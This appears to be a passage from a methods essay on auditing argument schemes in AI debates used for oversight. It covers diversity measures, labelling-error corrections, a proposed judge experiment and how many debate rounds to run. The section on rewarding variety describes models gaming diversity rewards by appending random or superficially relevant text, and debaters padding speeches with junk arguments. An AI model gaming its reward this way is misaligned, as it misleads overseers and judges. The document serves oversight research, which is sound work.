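| 4 | Early | The mill at Thorn has the same plan and dates from the 1780s. | Analogy |
| 5 | Late | Machine-cut nails hold the roof together. | Sign |
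| 6 | Late | The bricks are a size that local kilns first made after 1800. | Sign |
| 7 | Late | Reyes, a surveyor, dates the mill to the 1810s. | Expert opinion |
| 8 | Late | The mill at Wick has the same kind of wheel and dates from 1812. | Analogy |

Each side then replies twice, with four arguments in each reply.

| | Side and reply | Argument | Label | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Late, first | Lund has studied only medieval churches. | Objection to 1: field question | New premises |
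| 10 | Late, first | The builders took the dated stone from an older house. | Objection to 2: another explanation for the sign | New premises |
| 11–12 | Late, first | The nails and the mill at Wick again | Sign; analogy | Restatements |
| 13 | Early, first | A bill shows that the owner replaced the roof in 1821. | Objection to 5: another explanation for the sign | New premises |
| 14 | Early, first | Okafor's own survey dates the mill to the 1780s. | Expert opinion | New premises |
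| 15 | Early, first | A traveller wrote in 1794 that she had watched the mill grind corn. | Witness testimony | New scheme |
| 16 | Early, first | Lund's date again | Expert opinion | Restatement |
| 17 | Late, second | Nobody has found a tax record from before 1803 that mentions the mill. | Ignorance | New scheme |
| 18–20 | Late, second | The nails, the bricks and Reyes's date again | Sign; sign; expert opinion | Restatements |
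| 21–24 | Early, second | Okafor's date, Lund's date, the stone and local belief again | Expert opinion; expert opinion; sign; popular opinion | Restatements |

Of the 16 later arguments, ten are restatements, four add new premises and two use new schemes. The roof bill is among the most useful evidence the judge hears because it explains the nails without requiring a late date for the walls, but it adds no new scheme. The missing tax record introduces a new scheme, though it is weak evidence if few tax records survive.

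The auditor should also note which objections each restatement leaves unanswered. For example, when the early side returns to the dated stone, it doesn't answer the objection that the stone came from an older house.

### The effective number of schemes

The whole debate contains six schemes, but sign and expert opinion account for 17 of the 24 arguments. A plain count gives the single argument from ignorance as much weight as the nine from sign. The effective number of schemes corrects for this. It is the number of equally common schemes that would give the same diversity, and ecologists use the same measure for species. The auditor first calculates the Shannon entropy, H, from each scheme's share *p* of the arguments:

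H = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

effective number of schemes = exp(H)

If eight arguments divide evenly among four schemes, the effective number is 4. If five follow one scheme and the other three schemes have one argument each, it falls to 2.9.

| Part of the Calder debate | Sign | Expert opinion | Analogy | Popular opinion | Witness testimony | Ignorance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
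| Openings | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Whole debate | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Whole debate without restatements | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |

The replies raise the effective number by only 0.6, even though they give the judge six new arguments. Without the two new schemes, the number would have fallen to 3.4, because most of the other replies belong to schemes that were already common. The effective number describes the mix of schemes and can leave out most of what a judge learns.

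For comparison, Visser and colleagues print a scheme for 488 arguments from the 2016 Clinton–Trump debate. These fall under 38 schemes, with an effective number of 18.7, or 19.6 if the 14 unclassified arguments count as one more scheme. The Calder debate's effective number is 4.3, but part of the gap is due to its size, because 24 arguments leave little room for rare schemes. A random 24 arguments from the Clinton–Trump debate would contain about 13 schemes on average, with an effective number of about 11. The Calder debate's range of schemes is still much narrower, as one would expect when the only question is a date.

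### How labelling errors change the result

Now suppose that all 16 later arguments had used the four schemes from the openings, so that the true number of new schemes was zero. A labeller chooses from 60 schemes and gets 30 per cent of the labels wrong, with each mistake equally likely to produce any of the 59 wrong labels. Of those 59 schemes, 56 were absent from the openings. Even if every opening label is right, the expected number of later arguments that seem to use a new scheme is:

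16 × 0.30 × 56/59 = 4.6

With 32 later arguments it would be 9.1, so a longer debate would look more inventive even if the debaters only repeated themselves. Mislabelling an opening argument can also make repetition look new. If the labeller gets argument 3 wrong, no opening argument is labelled as popular opinion, and the restatement of argument 3 at the end looks like a new scheme.

In the 24-argument debate, which has two new schemes, this labeller would report about six. The effective number would also rise. If the labeller got seven labels wrong (three for sign, two for expert opinion, one for analogy and one for popular opinion) and each mistake assigned a different unused scheme, the effective number would go from 4.3 to 9.2. This narrow debate would then look almost as varied as a sample from the election debate.

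Biologists have a similar problem when they count microbes by their DNA. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) explains that errors in reading the DNA produce false species that each appear once. Chiu and Chao discard the observed number of species seen once and estimate the true number from the species seen two, three and four times. An auditor could try this on schemes pooled from hundreds of debates. It would be unreliable for a single transcript, since even the Clinton–Trump debate has only four schemes that appear twice, three that appear three times and one that appears four times.

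A labeller who favours common schemes makes the opposite mistake. They might label the traveller's diary as expert opinion, because both rely on a source, and the missing tax record as a sign. The audit would then find no new schemes and an effective number of 3.3. A labeller who recognised each uncommon scheme only 40 per cent of the time would have a 36 per cent chance of missing both.

The study of moral dilemmas in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* may have had this problem. Its labelling model chose from 13 schemes and used a list of about 45 others only if none of the 13 fitted. The most common label was value-based practical reasoning. When the labelling model gave a piece of reasoning this label, it gave the matching justification the same label 80.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for the other schemes. The models being studied may actually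 use that scheme more consistently, but a labeller that used it as a default would produce the same pattern.

### Reducing and correcting the errors

One remedy is to use fewer, broader labels. Suppose the auditor uses eight families of schemes and the openings contain four of them. If the labeller still mislabels 30 per cent of arguments, with mistakes spread evenly, the expected number of false novelties among 16 later arguments falls from 4.6 to 2.7. If broader labels also halve the error rate, it falls to 1.4. But broad labels can hide real novelty. A family for all arguments that rely on a source would contain both Lund's testimony and the traveller's diary, so the diary would no longer count as a new kind of argument.

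A second labeller removes nearly all the random errors. If both labellers have the 30 per cent error rate and make independent mistakes, they will almost never choose the same wrong scheme, so accepting a new scheme only when both name it cuts the expected number of false ones from 4.6 to about 0.02. However, they will both recognise a real new scheme only 49 per cent of the time, and they will disagree about roughly half of all arguments, which a third person has to settle. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* used a similar arrangement to score how well models defended their reasoning. Two models gave the same result on 89.6 per cent of 3,389 pass-or-fail judgements, and people settled the other 352.

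The labellers must make different mistakes for this to work. *TRACE* gives a formula for the effective size of a panel of *n* members whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective panel size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Two models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to only 1.25 independent labellers, so an auditor who can afford it should replace one of them with a person.

The auditor can also estimate the errors and subtract them. This requires a sample with trusted labels and a confusion matrix, which shows how often the labeller gives each label to arguments of each true scheme. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends using the matrix to find labels that the model overuses or underuses, then reading five to ten examples of each common error to see whether the model or the reference label is wrong. Labellers use catch-all categories such as "none of these" inconsistently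 unless the instructions specify when they apply.

To correct the number of new schemes, the auditor needs two figures from the matrix. Let *r* be the share of real new-scheme arguments that the labeller marks as new, and *f* the share of other arguments that the labeller wrongly marks as new. The Rogan–Gladen correction is:

true share = (observed share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For the 30 per cent labeller, *r* is 0.98 and *f* is 0.285. If the labeller marks 6 of the 16 later arguments as new schemes, the observed share is 0.375. The corrected share is 0.09/0.695, or 13 per cent, which is about two arguments. This is correct, but the formula is unreliable for one debate. If the labeller had marked four as new, the corrected number would have been about −1. The typical error is 2.4 arguments for a single debate and 0.24 for an average over 100 debates.

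An error of three percentage points in the estimate of *f* shifts the corrected count by about 0.6 arguments per debate, and labeling more debates won't reduce that shift. Keeping the error within that margin takes roughly 900 hand-checked arguments that use old schemes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false positives distort an estimate most when the thing being counted is rare, as new schemes are likely to be. It also recommends drawing the hand-checked sample in the same way as the material being measured, so an auditor of debates between models should hand-check arguments from those debates.

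The same approach can correct the share of every scheme at once. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this version and suggests merging rare categories first. With 60 schemes, there are 3,540 possible ways to mistake one for another, while with eight families there are 56. Even a perfect correction fixes only the totals and can't identify which arguments are new, so a person still has to check any argument the auditor wants to use in an experiment.

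### An experiment that links labels to verdicts

Existing debate experiments can't separate the effects of restatements, new premises and new schemes, because a single reply can contain all three. The experiment below would separate them. It uses real questions with known answers, and each judge reads a randomly chosen version of the debate. The examples come from the Calder debate for convenience.

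| Version | What follows the openings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Openings alone | Nothing | – |
| Restatements | Opening arguments in other words | An architectural historian has placed the mill in the 1780s. |
| New premises | New facts under schemes from the openings | The estate paid a miller in 1793 and owned no other mill, which is a sign that this one was working. |
| New schemes | The same new facts under schemes absent from the openings | The miller paid in 1793 worked either at this mill or at another on the estate. There was no other, so he worked at this one (argument from alternatives). |

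The new-premises and new-schemes versions contain the same facts, so any difference in their results comes from the way the debaters argue. The three longer versions have the same number of words. The restatement version shows the effect of repetition and length alone, so it is the right comparison for measuring the effect of the new facts.

Both sides add the same number of arguments in every version. If only the side with the right answer gained new facts, accuracy would almost certainly rise, and we would learn little about debate. Software or a person should also check the facts, because listeners are poor at noticing false ones.

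The main result is the share of judges who choose the right answer, which is more informative than how many change their minds. If 30 judges in 100 switch, 25 to the right answer and 5 away from it, the number who are right rises by 20. If 15 switch each way, that number stays the same. Judges should also give a probability for each answer, so that the experimenters can calculate the agent score difference and see which additions favour a truthful debater.

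Suppose judges are right 70 per cent of the time with restatements and the experimenters want to detect an increase to 75 per cent. They plan three comparisons: restatements with openings alone, new premises with restatements, and new schemes with new premises. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, with a stricter threshold to allow for the three comparisons, the number of verdicts for each version is about:

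10.5 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,670

That makes about 6,700 verdicts for the four versions. If each person judges ten questions, the experiment needs around 670 people, somewhat more than the 507 who took part in Carro and colleagues' five experiments. Detecting a ten-point increase would take only about 1,560 verdicts. The experimenters should spread the verdicts over many questions, perhaps 200, because with only a handful of debates, one striking fact could decide the result.

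Finding no difference would also be useful in an experiment of this size, because the margin of error on each comparison would be about three percentage points, small enough to rule out a large benefit from new schemes. The experimenters could try the materials on model judges first, but people and models may respond differently to new material.

### Scoring the critical questions

An auditor can also ask how thoroughly a debate tests each argument. *TRACE*, published in July 2026, proposes a standard record for an AI system's reasoning, which includes the scheme of each argument and the fate of its critical questions. One of its scores combines the two:

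scheme fit = F1 of the scheme labels × share of applicable critical questions answered

Walton gives six critical questions for Lund's testimony. The longer Calder debate answers two of them, so coverage is 33 per cent. The late side answers the field question by saying that Lund has studied only churches. The judge also hears that Okafor agrees with Lund while Reyes does not, which answers the consistency question. If the labeller has an F1 of 0.65, the scheme fit is 0.22.

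The auditor should report the two numbers separately rather than multiply them. Multiplying makes some sense, because a wrong scheme label brings the wrong questions, but a low combined score could mean either that the labeller was poor or that the debaters left many doubts unexamined, and an overseer would respond differently in each case. Coverage also counts a damaging answer the same as a reassuring one, so the answer about Lund's field raises the score even though it weakens her testimony. *TRACE* calls for a record of which questions the speaker dodged and which defeated the argument, and this is more informative to an overseer than the percentage.

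*TRACE* proposes an eight-stage procedure but reports no experimental results. It says the procedure isn't worth using if a single model call can write an equally good record at a similar cost. An auditor could test the four labelling steps the same way, by comparing them with a single prompt that asks a model to do all four.

The audit also suggests an easy test for model judges. Removing decisive evidence should change the verdict, while removing or paraphrasing speech that adds no evidence should not. In the Calder debate, a sound judge should be less confident of an early date without the traveller's diary, but just as confident without arguments 21 to 24, which are restatements. If a judge changes sides when those four are removed, it is responding to repetition.

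### What happens if debaters earn points for variety

A developer who finds that new arguments help judges might want to reward debaters for making them. Prompts already encourage novelty. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) tells debaters in their prompt that they will be penalized for repetition, but gives higher priority to decisive tests and verified quotations. A numerical reward in training would push debaters toward new arguments much more strongly than a prompt does.

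Two experiments outside debate show how a model can exploit a reward for diversity. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), researchers rewarded a model for diversity and for correct answers to school mathematics problems. It learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers counted diversity only if the response resembled the question, the model switched to irrelevant text that was superficially on topic. The problem did not occur when a reward model scored the quality of the whole response.

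In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), rewarding diversity in all responses made them much longer and severely reduced accuracy. Adding a length penalty kept them shorter, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct responses worked. A developer could do the same for debates on practice questions with known answers, but not on the questions where oversight matters most, because nobody knows which debater is right.

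A debater rewarded for new schemes could add a weak analogy, an appeal to popular opinion and a distant consequence to every speech. The effective number of schemes would rise, and the opponent would have to use words answering them. *TRACE* warns that a system could inflate a similar score with junk alternatives, and recommends pass-or-fail checks for unsupported premises and overclaiming before any overall score. For debate, that would mean ignoring a new argument until someone has checked that its facts are true and relevant to the answer.

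Word limits would help. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words stopped critics from exploiting the judge, but could also keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. It is safer to keep scheme counts out of the reward and use them only to monitor a sample of debates.

### Deciding how many turns to pay for

Together, the audit and the experiment would let an overseer estimate the value of another round of replies. In the longer Calder debate, the first replies from the two sides contain five of the six new arguments. The second replies contain the sixth, about tax records, and seven restatements. Ending the debate after the first replies would halve the number of replies and lose only the tax records argument.

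One debate can't justify a general rule, so suppose the same pattern appears across hundreds. Suppose also that in the experiment, restatements don't improve accuracy and a round with useful new premises raises it by five percentage points. If such premises appear in one in ten of the audited second rounds, adding a second round to every debate would raise accuracy by about half a percentage point. The overseer would then have to run about 200 extra rounds to correct one verdict. That may be worthwhile for a decision about releasing a dangerous model and wasteful for grading routine code.

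Other results would call for different changes. If restatements help because judges miss points, a short summary may help as much and take less work. If new schemes help, the overseer could bring in a critic from another company or give the debaters a list of critical questions. If nearly all the benefit comes from one good objection, a single critique is the better choice, as Elasky and colleagues recommend for scoring answers.

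Two studies give some reason to try short debates first. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between debates of two and four turns, but they used simple mathematics problems and noted that longer debates may matter only for harder ones. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) tested models that exchange answers to solve a problem together. Accuracy was close to its peak between the second and fifth rounds, and later rounds mostly added computation.

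An overseer could also decide after each round whether to continue. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) has a model rate how closely the participants agree and applies a statistical stopping rule to the ratings. That suits cooperating models, but debaters with assigned answers never agree, so an overseer would have to track the judge's odds instead, and *TRACE* describes a rule of this kind. If the overseer accepts a 5 per cent chance of each kind of mistake, the debate stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 for either answer. A judge who starts at even odds would pass that threshold after three independent arguments for the same answer, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, because the odds would then be 27 to 1. *TRACE* also ends the exchange when the debaters repeat themselves without adding new information.
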